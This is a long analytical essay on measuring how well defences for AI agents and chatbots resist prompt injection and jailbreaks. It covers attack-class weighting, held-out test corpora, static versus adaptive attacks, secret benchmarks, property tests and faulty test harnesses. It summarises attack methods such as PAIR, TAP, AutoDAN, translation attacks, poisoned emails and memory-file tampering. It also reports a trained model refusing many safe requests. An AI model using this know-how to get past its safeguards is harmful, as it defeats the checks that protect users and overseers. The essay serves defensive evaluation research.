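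Like the block rate, the ASR of a whole attack set is an average over its classes, weighted by their shares:

ASR = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here *w* is a class's share of the cases and *a* is the ASR within that class. Someone else's attack set can give a higher ASR because a larger share of its cases come from classes that the defence handles badly, which changes *w*. Its cases can also be harder for the defence than the author's own cases in the same class, which raises *a*.

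The table gives an invented example with six classes. Most of the defence author's test cases are in the classes that the defence handles best, and none are in class F.

| Class | Author's share of cases | ASR on the author's kind of case | Contribution to the author's ASR | ASR on new cases by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1% | 0.30 points | 5% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 0.60 points | 8% |
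| C | 20% | 2% | 0.40 points | 10% |
| D | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points | 15% |
| E | 5% | 40% | 2.00 points | 50% |
| F | 0% | 60% | 0 points | 65% |

The author reports an attack success rate of 4.1%. With equal numbers of cases in each class, the same defence would have a rate of 18.3%. If someone else also wrote new cases in every class, it would be 25.5%.

To separate the two effects, write *w*′ and *a*′ for the shares and ASRs in the new set. The change in ASR is the sum over all classes of

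(*w*′ − *w*) × *a* + *w*′ × (*a*′ − *a*)

The first term is the effect of the mix, 14.3 points here, and the second is the effect of the new cases, 7.2 points. The split depends slightly on the order of the changes. New cases in the author's original mix would give an ASR of 10.7%, so if the cases are changed first, they account for 6.6 points and the mix for 14.9.

In this example, new cases raise the ASR by the largest factor where the defence looked best. It rises fivefold in class A but hardly changes in class F. A real defence could well show the same pattern, because its developers have had the most practice on the classes with the most test cases.

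If the author publishes the ASR for each class, readers can correct for the mix by recalculating the average with different weights. But an author with no cases in class F has no ASR to publish for it, and nobody would learn about the 60% until someone wrote those cases. The result for class E would also be very uncertain, because a set of 200 cases would include only ten from that class, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true ASR anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

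Correcting for the second effect requires new cases; recalculating the existing results is not enough. For example, Maiorano's filter blocked fewer of the paraphrased jailbreaks, and a different mix of attack types cannot explain the drop, because the paraphrases were still the same kind of attack. A gate that checks payments against a list of approved payees would be much less sensitive to rewording, because it does not read the email that led to the payment.

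### A near-perfect score on an author's own attacks

*Parallax* reports that its gate blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) in its standard configuration, with no false positives, and all 280 in its strictest configuration. The test sends harmful tool calls directly to the gate, as if an attacker had already taken over the agent. This is a good design because the model's own refusals cannot improve the result.

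Three misses in 280 cases give a miss rate of 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 3%. The interval accounts for chance variation among cases from the same source, but not for the different attacks another author might think of.

*Parallax* introduces both the gate and the classification of threats that the gate is meant to stop. These threats include encoded commands, sequences of harmless-looking steps and attacks on the gate itself, so the design is not narrow. The result is good evidence that the gate works as its designer intended. Finding out whether it also stops attacks that its designer did not think of would require testing it on attacks from another source. AgentTrust's rules have had something close to such a test.

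### AgentTrust's rules on three corpora

Yang's project has produced three collections of cases, or corpora. Each case is a proposed action with a label for the correct verdict.

The first corpus has 300 cases, which Yang used to develop the rules. Scores on its current version show how quickly rules can fit a test. An early release with 22 rules gave the correct verdict in 44.3% of cases. Adding 46 rules raised this to 94.0%, and another 18, along with fixes to the test program, raised it to 97.7%. Yang then added 84 more rules and a component that decodes disguised commands, and the score fell to 97.0%.

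The project wrote the second corpus, of 630 cases, after freezing a release of the rules. It covers more programming languages and tools, and about 95 of its cases use disguised commands. When a case revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test. Yang says the result is therefore not a test on unseen attacks.

When Yang removed the decoding component, the miss rate stayed at 5.4% on the 300 cases in the first corpus but rose from 6.4% to 15.7% on the 630 cases in the second. A developer who tested only on the first corpus would have had no reason to keep the component.

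The third corpus has 189 cases on subjects such as cloud accounts, databases and software packages. Yang's follow-up report (2026), also called *AgentTrust*, uses it as a held-out test. The project built the cases with a language model and labelled them using written criteria. An outside annotator then labelled all 224 original cases without seeing those labels. The project discarded the 31 cases on which the annotator disagreed, so the final set should have fairly clear answers. Yang calls this corpus external, but it comes from the same project as the other two.

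The table combines results from the three reports. Its miss rates come from *Evaluate the Stack* and differ from those in the original report by one case in each of the first two corpora.

| Corpus | Dangerous actions | Missed by the rules | Correct verdicts by the rules, all cases | Correct verdicts by language models, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, the development set | 129 | 6.2% | 95.0% | 82.3% |
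| 630 cases, after a freeze but with later patches | 344 | 6.1% | 95.4% | 85.1% |
| 189 cases, held out | 87 | 52.9% | 48.1% | 83.6–85.2% |

The language model in the first two rows is DeepSeek-V3 with a short prompt. The range in the last row covers four models from two providers.

The rules outperform a language model on the first two corpora but do far worse than one on the third. The language models' scores hardly change across the three, which suggests that the third corpus is not simply harder. A comparison using a single model also suggests this. A newer DeepSeek model missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions in the 630-case corpus but only 5 of the 87 (5.7%) in the held-out one, where it also wrongly flagged 13 of the 58 safe actions. The held-out cases may suit language models, though, since a language model helped to construct them.

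Those DeepSeek figures come from runs in which Yang hid each case's short description of the action, which often names the threat when the action is dangerous. When the model could read these descriptions, it missed none of the 87 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged only five safe ones. The drop from five misses to none could be chance, but the drop in false alarms is harder to attribute to chance. An author who writes the case, the label and the description can easily give away the answer by accident.

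Pooling the three corpora hides most of the problem because the held-out corpus supplies only 87 of the 560 dangerous actions. The rules miss 13.4% of the pooled actions, but the miss rate would be 21.7% if each corpus had equal weight.

### Overfitting, or a subject the rules never covered

The jump from about 6% to 53% does not prove that the rules had overfitted. Yang points out that AgentTrust's default rules do not target the subjects in the held-out corpus. Rules written only for ordinary files and commands might have done just as badly on cloud accounts, even if the person who wrote them had never seen a test case.

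Yang also partly tests this explanation. The project wrote an extra pack of cloud rules from other cases, without consulting the held-out corpus. With the pack, the rules missed 29 of the 87 dangerous actions (33.3%), down from 46 (52.9%). Missing cloud rules therefore account for at least a third of the original misses. The 17 newly caught actions were probably among the easier cases, because four language-model judges had already caught all of them.

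A miss rate of 33.3% is still more than five times the rate on the earlier corpora. Yang argues that no rule that matches text can catch most of the remaining misses. An attacker stealing a stored password might use the same command as an engineer who reads it to fix a fault. The results by subject fit this argument. The cloud pack raised the share of correct verdicts from 40% to 70% for cloud identity and secrets, but left it at 29% for databases and 50% for software packages.

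Yang calls this limit structural, but the evidence doesn't establish that. One pack of cloud rules failed to improve the results for databases and packages, but someone else might write better rules for them. The DeepSeek model also caught 82 of the 87 dangerous actions in the corpus from the action alone while allowing most of the safe ones, so most of the dangerous actions can't be identical to safe ones. Their text usually contained enough information to raise suspicion, even if no simple pattern captured it.

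Both explanations concern the mix in the formula. The earlier corpora contained few or no cases from certain classes on which the rules do badly. There is much less sign of the other effect. The rules missed almost the same share of the 630 cases as of the 300 that Yang had used to develop them. Patching does not explain this, because the frozen and patched rules differed on only one dangerous action when Yang compared them on the 630 cases. The rules seem to have transferred well to new cases of the kinds anticipated in the project, but badly to other kinds.

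This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because nobody can calculate the two effects from the published categories. The first corpus sorts actions by type, such as file operations and network access, the second by tiers such as safe and dangerous, and the third by subject. If all three used one taxonomy, readers could compare miss rates class by class.

A fourth test shows why it helps to run an untuned defence on the same cases. AgentTrust's rules missed 431 (77%) of 558 command-line snippets from *RedCode-Exec*, a collection of risky code from a different team. Three language models that nobody had tuned on AgentTrust's cases also missed between 60% and 73% of the same snippets, so most of the high miss rate comes from the snippets or the scoring, not from the severe overfitting that the 77% alone would suggest. Yang treated every snippet as an action that the gate should block and counted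 a warning or a referral to a human as a miss, but the team that built the collection might have labelled some snippets differently.

### Changing only the training attacks

The AgentTrust corpora differ in subject, labels and method of construction, so they cannot isolate the effect of the attacks that shaped the defence. An experiment in *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so, though it concerns jailbreaks of a chatbot, not attacks on agents.

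Two versions of the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were trained to refuse disguised harmful requests. Their training differed only in the source of the attacks. For one version, the attacks came from a second model that had learned by trial and error to rewrite harmful requests. This attacker saw no examples of known jailbreaks and earned a reward only if the chatbot answered and the answer still served the original harmful purpose. For the other version, the attacks came from PAIR, an existing method in which a language model revises its prompt after each refusal.

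The researchers then attacked both versions with five methods: PAIR itself, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. TAP searches a branching set of prompts, AutoDAN repeatedly mutates prompts and keeps the best, and PAP uses persuasion techniques. They scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer.

The version trained on the trial-and-error attacks reduced the average score by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. The version trained on PAIR reduced it by 28.6%. The PAIR-trained version improved sharply against PAIR but much less against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. A team that trained and tested only on PAIR would have seen only the sharp improvement.

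If anything, the comparison favours the PAIR-trained version, because one of the five tests uses the method it was trained on, while the other version was trained on none of the five. Without the PAIR test, the PAIR-trained version's average reduction would have been 50.6%.

The experiment by Markasserithodi and colleagues supports the claim that training on one family of attacks transfers less well than training on a broader collection. It does not rule out, as they had intended, that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would have worked as well, because attacks from a single method are not a varied set. A third version, trained on a mixture of several known methods, would have tested whether the trial-and-error attacks have any further advantage.

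A defence can also become fitted to the harmless requests used to measure its false-positive rate. The model trained on the trial-and-error attacks refused none of 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public collection that also supplied the harmless examples in its training. It complied with only 44.4% of 250 safe requests from XSTest, which resemble unsafe ones. XSTest is much harder by design, so the shared source of training and test requests probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the Alpaca result alone would not have shown how cautious the model had become.

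### How different a held-out family is

Defences sometimes do well against attack families they were not trained on. The same model had not trained on attacks prepared with PAIR or with GCG, the method that searches for a string of characters, yet it let none of them through in a standard test from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. It did let through 27.8% of a set of handwritten role-play prompts.

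Zeros like these are hard to interpret without a baseline, because the attacks in this part of the test were ready-made prompts developed against other models, and the model might have resisted many of them before its extra training. When PAIR was run afresh against the model, so that it could respond to the defence, the harm score fell by only 20% to 28%, a much smaller reduction than with the ready-made PAIR prompts.

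Developers who have several families of attack can test a detector on each family in turn, training it only on the others each time. If it catches nearly every attack in every test, that is stronger evidence that it will cope with new kinds of attack when the families differ more in ways that matter to the detector.

The five methods that Markasserithodi and colleagues used for testing find prompts in very different ways, but the prompts may be much more alike. The attacker used in training learned to use fictional settings, personas and academic contexts. Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest that its attacks transferred because the same devices recur in AutoDAN, PAP and TAP. PIAtlas classifies text without regard to how an attacker found it, so it would probably put many of these prompts in the same classes.

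The trained model's mistakes support this reading. On XSTest, it answered 96% of the safe questions about the privacy of public figures but only 16% of those about fictional characters. It answered 8% of safe requests set in games or stories. It seems to have learned to treat fiction as a sign of an unsafe request, which would help against any attack family that relies on fiction. Training helped little against translation attacks, which don't use fiction. The score fell from 0.091 to 0.079 on one set of requests and rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on the other. These scores were already low before training, which left little room for improvement.

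A family's name is therefore a poor guide to whether the family is new to the defence. Testers can classify the training families and the held-out family under an outside taxonomy and see which classes they share. They can also train a simple word-matching detector on the training families. If it also catches the held-out attacks, the wording is probably similar enough that a more sophisticated detector's success shows little. Testers should also look at who generated the text. When Damianakis and Psounis grouped attacks automatically, the groups depended heavily on the wording of each benchmark. A detector could likewise learn one generator's style and then do well on every family that generator produced.

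Ordinary messages need the same treatment, because a detector that flags everything would catch every held-out attack. If the attacks come from a language model and the ordinary messages come from real inboxes, the detector might just learn to tell machine-written text from human writing. Including harmless messages from the same language model in the test set would reveal this.

Suppose the payment assistant's attack families are urgent invoices, overdue bills and final demands. All three contain instructions to send money quickly, so a detector trained on any two will probably catch the third. A harder family to hold out would be emails falsely stating that a builder has changed bank accounts. These contain no instruction or urgency, and the assistant would make the payment because its user had asked it to.

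## Why a fixed attack set overstates robustness

Holding out a family of attacks keeps developers from fitting a defence to it, but the held-out attacks still don't adapt to the defence. A real attacker can revise an attack that fails. For example, if a payment assistant ignores a malicious email, the sender may notice that no money has arrived, reword the email and send it again.

An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the defence it faces. Whether an attack is static or adaptive depends on the defence under test, not on how it was made. For example, the AgentLAB attacks that Li and colleagues ran against ToolFence were static in that test, even though they started as adaptive attacks on another model.

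### The argument and its premises

The argument against relying on a fixed set has two premises:

1. A real attacker can observe what happens to his attacks and try again.
2. The people who assembled the fixed set chose its attacks without regard to this defence.

If both are true, a low ASR on the set does not limit what an adapting attacker can achieve. The ASR is an average over the attacks in the set, but an attacker can keep trying until something works and then use only that.

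People who write an independently sourced attack set have not seen the defence, so they can neither avoid its weak points to make it look good nor target them. If none of 600 such attacks succeeds, the usual 95% upper limit on the attack success rate (ASR) is about 0.5%. That limit applies only to further attacks from the same source, so it does not cover attacks written for this defence.

Even within a fixed set, the average attack success rate (ASR) can be far below what an attacker could get by choosing the most effective attacks. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo et al., 2026) ran 450 fixed attacks on three models, each inside three agent frameworks. Claude Opus 5 had an ASR of 4.44%, or 60 successes in 1,350 runs. But 17 of the 60 came from only 30 runs of one type of attack, which arrived through network content and aimed to delete or corrupt an important asset. Picking out the most successful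 type after seeing the results exaggerates its success rate somewhat. Still, an attacker who learned about this weakness would send only that type of attack, and the system's owner could infer little about the attacker's chances from the 4.44% average.

Retrying also helps an attacker. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. An automated adaptive attacker had an ASR of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the ASR after *k* attempts would be

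1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p* = 4.7%, the ASR would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured ASR rose more slowly, probably because some targets are much harder to attack than others. But it was 13 times as high after a hundred attempts as after one, and most fixed sets count only one attempt per case.

### Attackers who get one attempt

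The first premise fails for some attackers. Some may get only one attempt, because a failed attack can trigger an alert that gets them blocked. Others may be able to retry but get no feedback, for example because they want to corrupt a private report that they will never see. If these attackers also have nowhere to practise, they have to guess what will work. A fixed set can then give a fair estimate of their success, as long as its attacks resemble the ones they would send.

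An attacker who gets only one attempt on a victim may have practised elsewhere first. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind simulate such an attacker. It tries many versions of an attack on the model, using invented conversations and private data, and then submits only the best one. That attack has to work in conversations that were not used to develop it.

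Shi and colleagues tested three search methods against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. In every scenario, at least one method produced an attack that succeeded in over 70% of the new conversations. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop. These results show that limiting attempts against the victim protects little if the attacker can practise on a copy. They don't describe what a Gemini user faces today, because the model is old and the tests left out the extra safeguards in Google's products.

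An attacker can copy a published defence by setting it up around a commercially available model, but a gate that relies on private settings, such as a user's list of approved payees, is harder to reproduce. The right test therefore depends on what the attacker can do.

| What the attacker can do | The closest test |
|---|---|
| Make one attempt, with no copy to practise on | A fixed, independently sourced set with one attempt per case |
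| Make many attempts without learning which ones worked | Several different fixed attacks per case, counting the case as a success for the attacker if any of them works |
| Practise on a copy, then make one attempt | A search against a copy, then a single attempt on each new case |
| Make many attempts and see the result of each | A search against the defended system itself, with a stated limit on attempts |

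### Defences tested both ways

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

A newer paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), allows a closer comparison because it tested the same seven existing defences with both static and adaptive attacks. It ran the tests on AgentDojo with two small models. The static attacks were fixed templates, run on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks came from six automated methods that observe how the defended agent behaves and revise the injection. Four of these methods could make between 80 and 260 queries per case, so the paper tested the adaptive attacks on only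 40 cases.

With Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues took the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. Averaged over the seven defences, the attack success rate (ASR) was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. The table gives the Qwen3-4B results for no defence, for four of the seven defences, and for RETA, a new defence they propose.

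| Defence | Average ASR, static | Average ASR, adaptive | Highest ASR, static | Highest ASR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 29.1% | 28.3% | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text | 3.3% | 33.8% | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON, which masks the user's task | 3.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign, a trained model | 3.5% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 25.0% |
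| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 7.5% |

PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign look about equally good against the static attacks, but their results differ greatly against the adaptive ones. PIGuard cut the average attack success rate to a tenth of the undefended rate on the static attacks, but did no better than no defence once the attacks could adapt to it.

The two tests are not directly comparable, though, because He and colleagues chose the 40 cases for being vulnerable. In each of them, at least one fixed attack had worked on the undefended model. Selecting cases this way raises the ASR even if the attacks don't adapt. The static attacks succeeded against the undefended model about a third of the time. If all the static successes against a defence also fell within that third, testing only those cases would roughly triple the defence's ASR. PIGuard's ASR would then be about 10%, far below its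 average of 33.8% under adaptive attacks, so selection probably explains only a small part of its rise. MetaSecAlign's would be nearly 11%, close to its adaptive average of 12.5%, so the evidence that adaptation weakens it is much less clear. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would give a cleaner comparison.

The small number of cases also makes the figures imprecise. PIGuard's 50% is 20 successes in 40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%.

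The adaptive figures could also be too low. The best adaptive method succeeded against the undefended model in only 57.5% of the 40 cases, even though a fixed attack had already worked in every one. An adaptive ASR reflects only what one search found within its budget, and a better search could find more.

This also applies to RETA's low figures, which its developers measured themselves. Successful attacks on RETA took a median of 19 rounds of revision, compared with 11 for MetaSecAlign, so RETA seems to make the attacker work harder. However, under adaptive attack, the agent completed only 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA, compared with 69.2% with MetaSecAlign.

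When He et al. move from templates to automated search, the attacks begin to respond to the defence, and far more effort goes into each one. Shi et al. come closer to separating these two changes. They ran the same three search methods against the undefended model and then against the defended one, and tried both sets of attacks on the defended model. They did this for eight defences, all in a scenario where the attacker tries to steal a passport number through the user's calendar. The attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as the others in 16 of the 24 comparisons.

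In the other eight, attacks developed without the defence worked better against it than adaptive attacks did. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback about which changes improve an attack, even though the model is still vulnerable. A low adaptive ASR can therefore mean that the search failed to find attacks that would have worked. Testers can guard against this by also trying attacks developed against the undefended model and reporting the higher ASR.

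### A gate that held against one adaptive attack

Most of the defences that He et al. tested depend on recognising or ignoring malicious text. Rewording an attack should help much less against a gate that checks actions against fixed rules, because the attacker still has to either achieve the goal through actions the rules allow or change the rules.

Narisetty and colleagues tested one such gate, Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. A language model writes the permissions and can update them during a task. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack aimed at this model and ran it on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites. They repeated the whole experiment three times and averaged the results.

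| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The average ASR did not rise under the adaptive attack. This is consistent with the roughly 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's developers had reported under their own adaptive attacks. The workspace suite is uninformative here because the agent ignored every attack in it even without a defence. In banking the ASR rose from 1.9% to 3.7%, which is still low. The rise of 1.8 points is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3 points), although Narisetty and colleagues dismiss it as within one standard deviation.

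Narisetty and colleagues are cautious about this result. The agent ran on a weak model with seven billion parameters, and the same model wrote Progent's permissions, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. The test covered few tasks and has not been peer-reviewed. They tried only one adaptive attack, and they suspect that the changes meant to get it past the gate made it less persuasive to the agent. The fall in ASR on Slack could therefore reflect a weaker attack rather than a strong defence. They did not try an automated search or an attack that uses only permitted actions. They also have a commercial interest, because their company is building security tools on the same principle.

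Their attack also tests only part of the first premise. They wrote it knowing how Progent works, but it was a single handwritten template, not a search that revises each attack after it fails. This is some evidence that knowing about Progent isn't enough to defeat it, but little evidence about an attacker who can keep trying. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

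### What happens when an attack set becomes public

A fixed attack set is still useful for comparing defences and for estimating how they would do against attackers who don't adapt. It becomes less useful for both once it is public, because developers can tune their defences on it just as they can on their own cases. They may do so by accident, for example by using a model whose training data included the set.

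One answer is to keep the attacks secret, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* does to prevent overfitting and avoid giving attackers useful material. MLCommons publishes its taxonomy, scoring rubric and an overall result for each system, but withholds the attack prompts, the code that generates them and the names of the techniques. It also withholds the prompts and decision thresholds of its automated evaluator, since developers could otherwise optimise their systems to satisfy the evaluator without making them safer.

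The main drawback is that outsiders cannot rerun the benchmark, check that MLCommons implemented an attack properly or look for mistakes in the scoring. MLCommons keeps the full records and lets authorised auditors and researchers examine them under controlled conditions. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack implementations. This is a real check, but readers still have to trust reviewers whom MLCommons approves.

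Secrecy also limits what developers can learn. The public results show how much less safe each system becomes under attack, but not which category of attack causes the drop. MLCommons plans to publish those details once it can give margins of error for them, so this limit may be temporary.

An attack set is also hard to keep secret if testers use it often, because developers can record any attack sent to a model on their servers. All eight systems in the MLCommons test have openly available weights, so testers can avoid this problem by running them on their own machines, but this is often impossible with commercial agents. Keeping a set secret also does not make its attacks adaptive.

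One compromise is to publish only some of the cases. MLCommons does this for its ordinary safety benchmark, dividing more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private test set. Outsiders can inspect the practice set, and a system that does much better on it than on the test set has probably been fitted to the practice prompts.

Another answer is to publish the attacks but keep replacing or adding to them. Kuang and colleagues designed EvoRiskBench for this. A language model generates a case for a chosen entry point and harmful effect, such as a poisoned file that leads the agent to leak data. The researchers freeze the case and run it three times with one fixed model and agent framework. They keep the case if the attack succeeds at least twice. Otherwise, they send a record of what went wrong back to the generator, which tries again. Any change to a case creates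 a new version. The same process can produce further cases as agents and threats change.

Renewal preserves reproducibility, because anyone with a published edition can rerun it, but it makes results harder to compare across editions. If a defence has an ASR of 10% on one edition and 20% on the next, the defence may have become worse or the attacks harder. EvoRiskBench is especially prone to this problem because its cases have to work against a particular agent. If the researchers choose a stronger agent for the next edition, the cases that survive will probably be harder. Testers can partly correct for this by running an unchanged system on both editions. If its ASR also doubles, the new cases are probably harder. Kuang and colleagues report results for only one edition, which they plan to release, so the size of these shifts is unknown.

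New cases may also be too similar to old ones. The EvoRiskBench generator learns from the cases that succeeded before, which could lead it to repeat them with small changes. Similarly, when He and colleagues trained a model to generate attacks and rewarded it only for success, its attacks concentrated on two templates. Kuang and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring ten cases for each of the 45 combinations of entry point and effect. This ensures variety in where the attacks enter and what they do, but not in how they persuade the agent. A defence fitted to the wording of one edition might therefore do well on the next without being any more robust.

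Benchmark authors could also keep each edition private while it is in use and publish it when they replace it. Outsiders could then check the old results, and developers could not tune on the current attacks. But mistakes in an edition might go unnoticed until people had already relied on its results.

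## What author-built tests are good for, and how to report both kinds

A team that builds a defence should write its own attacks for it, even if it has an outside set. These tests can show whether the defence does what its developers claim and whether a later code change has broken it. They can also reach parts of the software that an outsider doesn't know about. The team cannot use them to estimate how often strangers' attacks will succeed.

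### Tests of a stated property

A property test checks a single claim about what a system does. Suppose the payment assistant asks its owner to approve each payment, and its developers claim that each approval works only once. To test this, they approve a £400 payment, let it go through, and submit the same approval again. If the money leaves the account twice, the claim is false, however rare such an attack may be. An outsider who writes malicious emails would probably never produce this case, because they can't tell from an inbox how the software stores approvals.

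*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind for software that connects agents to tools through MCP. It has 18 attack cases and 25 legitimate workflows, and it tests eight properties, one of which is that a tool's description cannot give an agent permission to do anything. No language model takes part. A script sends each forbidden request directly, so the result depends only on the software's checks. Liu calls the cases "deterministic property tests, not independent samples from an attack population".

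| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks prevented | Inconclusive | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation checks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 25 |
| Basic connection controls | 11 | 7 | 0 | 24 of 25 |
| The same controls, with every risky request declined | 3 | 14 | 1 | 14 of 25 |
| HCP, Liu's own system | 0 | 18 | 0 | 25 of 25 |
| A gateway with separate code and the same eight properties | 0 | 18 | 0 | 25 of 25 |

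All 18 attacks succeed when there are no checks, so each one can expose a fault. As with Metere's planted faults, the perfect scores at the bottom show only that the code works as intended. The 18 cases were not drawn from a wider population of attacks, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a sample and calculate an upper limit on the ASR (about 15%).

Liu also tested whether the cases exercise every part of HCP, by removing 16 checks one at a time from copies of the code and rerunning everything. Nine of the removals let at least one more attack succeed, and the other seven let no more succeed. Narrower tests showed that six of those seven checks still matter. The seventh is the audit log, which records attacks but does not stop them. One of the six makes the software work out which resource a call will use instead of trusting the caller's description. None of the 18 attacks depended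 on this check, but when Liu sent a request with a misleading description, the copy without the check allowed an unauthorised read. Any team can use this method to find parts of a defence that its own tests never reach, such as the AgentTrust component for multi-step attacks that Yang switched off without changing any result.

Testers who know how the software works also know which routes to try. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, study attacks on the files where an agent keeps its memory, instructions and settings. They tried six ways of tampering with a memory file under five kinds of protection. Making the file read-only stopped the agent from overwriting, extending or emptying it, but the agent could still delete the file, replace it, or restore its own write permission. A set of emails asking the agent to add a false memory might have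 tested only the routes that the read-only setting blocked. Three stronger protections stopped all six kinds of tampering, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

Property tests are also good at catching regressions, changes that break something that used to work. They are easy to rerun after every change, and a failure usually points to a specific fault. Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, describes 142 such tests for the components of an agent security layer, and notes that they are "not a formal proof of security". When a case reveals a fault, a team should add it to a regression set, even though this makes the set useless for estimating an ASR.

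Tests written for particular components can show what each one contributes, but as with ToolFence's checks, the measured contribution depends on how many cases of each kind the author includes. In a pilot benchmark of PRISM, Li ran 44 attacks and 36 harmless cases. Without its proxy, which checks tool calls against a policy, PRISM blocked 24 of the attacks (54.5%). With the proxy, it blocked 42 (95.5%). It wrongly blocked five harmless cases (13.9%) in both setups. All 18 of the newly blocked attacks were tool-abuse cases that Li had written to test the proxy. If Li had written only nine of these cases, the proxy would have raised the block rate from 69% to 94%.

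The 18 attacks leave out at least one way to leak data. In both of Liu's systems, an agent that is allowed to read a confidential note can copy its text into a message to any destination the agent is allowed to write to. Liu found this route in a separate experiment and reports it, but it does not affect the 18 out of 18 result.

Outside tasks can also reveal drops in task completion that don't appear in an author's own workflows. Liu ran three models on AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. The models completed 68 of 69 without any checks, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP, although both systems had completed all 25 of Liu's own workflows. Part of the drop comes from the permissions, which Liu took from AgentDojo's reference solutions. The systems refuse a call that differs from the reference in a detail such as a title, and a real owner might allow more.

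### Attacks that cannot happen

An outside set may include attacks that are impossible on the system being tested, because its writers didn't know that system. These attacks lower the ASR without testing the defence. Suppose 40 of a set's 100 cases poison an agent's memory, and a team runs the set on a payment assistant that has no memory. If six of the other 60 attacks succeed, the ASR is 6% over the whole set but 10% over the attacks that could have worked.

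*BLINDSPOT* deals with this through a rule about which attacks to run in which scenarios. Each attack family comes with a list of what it needs, such as particular tools, stored information or policies. Before a simulation starts, the benchmark checks whether the scenario provides them. If *s* is a scenario and *a* is an attack family, the valid pairs are

*C* = {(*s*, *a*) : *a* ∈ Applicable(*s*)}

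where Applicable(*s*) is the set of families whose needs *s* meets. For example, one family reuses an old approval after it has expired. It can run only in a scenario where approvals exist and can stop being valid. An attack through outside content needs a source that the agent reads and the attacker can influence.

Testers should apply such a rule to the system without its defence. If the payment assistant never had a memory, they should exclude memory attacks. But if a team removes the memory to stop those attacks, testers should count them as stopped, because the defence made them impossible. The drawback of removing the memory would then appear in the ordinary tasks that the assistant can no longer complete.

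The rule also leaves some room for error or bias, because testers have to list what each attack needs. A list that is too demanding would exclude attacks that could have worked in another form. If testers publish each excluded pair along with the missing feature, other people can challenge the exclusion.

### When the test itself is broken

When an attack never reaches the agent, nothing bad happens, so the result looks the same as if the defence had stopped it. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) looked for faults of this sort in an unnamed benchmark's harness and found four kinds. The harness is the software that sets up, runs and scores the tests.

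| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| The harness planted the attack text only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases | 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent but still counted as trials |
| The scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool, even for the user's own task | An ASR of 21.7% instead of 1.2% |
| The scorer blamed the defence for missing files and for models that cannot call tools | A false-positive rate of 10.3% instead of 6.7% |
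| The harness saved only percentages | Nobody could find the other faults from the results |

The first fault can make a defence look better than it is, while the second makes it look worse. To measure the second fault's effect, Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs with the faulty rule and with a corrected one that checks details such as the recipient of an email. Nothing else changed, so this is good evidence that the scoring rule caused the difference in results.

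The largest correction is harder to interpret. The original benchmark measured an ASR of 62.8% for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, while Shaw's corrected harness measures 0%. The model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 corrected tests and never followed it. But the corrected harness also delivers different attacks. The original mostly showed the model a single crude text, which the model may have obeyed, and it kept no records that could confirm this. Shaw warns that the 0% does not mean the model is safe, especially since none of the attacks adapted to it.

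Shaw's harness has several safeguards against these faults. Before a run, it checks that the environment has a place for the planted text, that the user's task will lead the agent to read that text, that the attacker's goal is achievable, and that the environment contains what the user's task needs. If any check fails, the run doesn't start. The harness also saves the details of every tool call, including which layer of the defence, if any, blocked it, so that others can rescore the runs.

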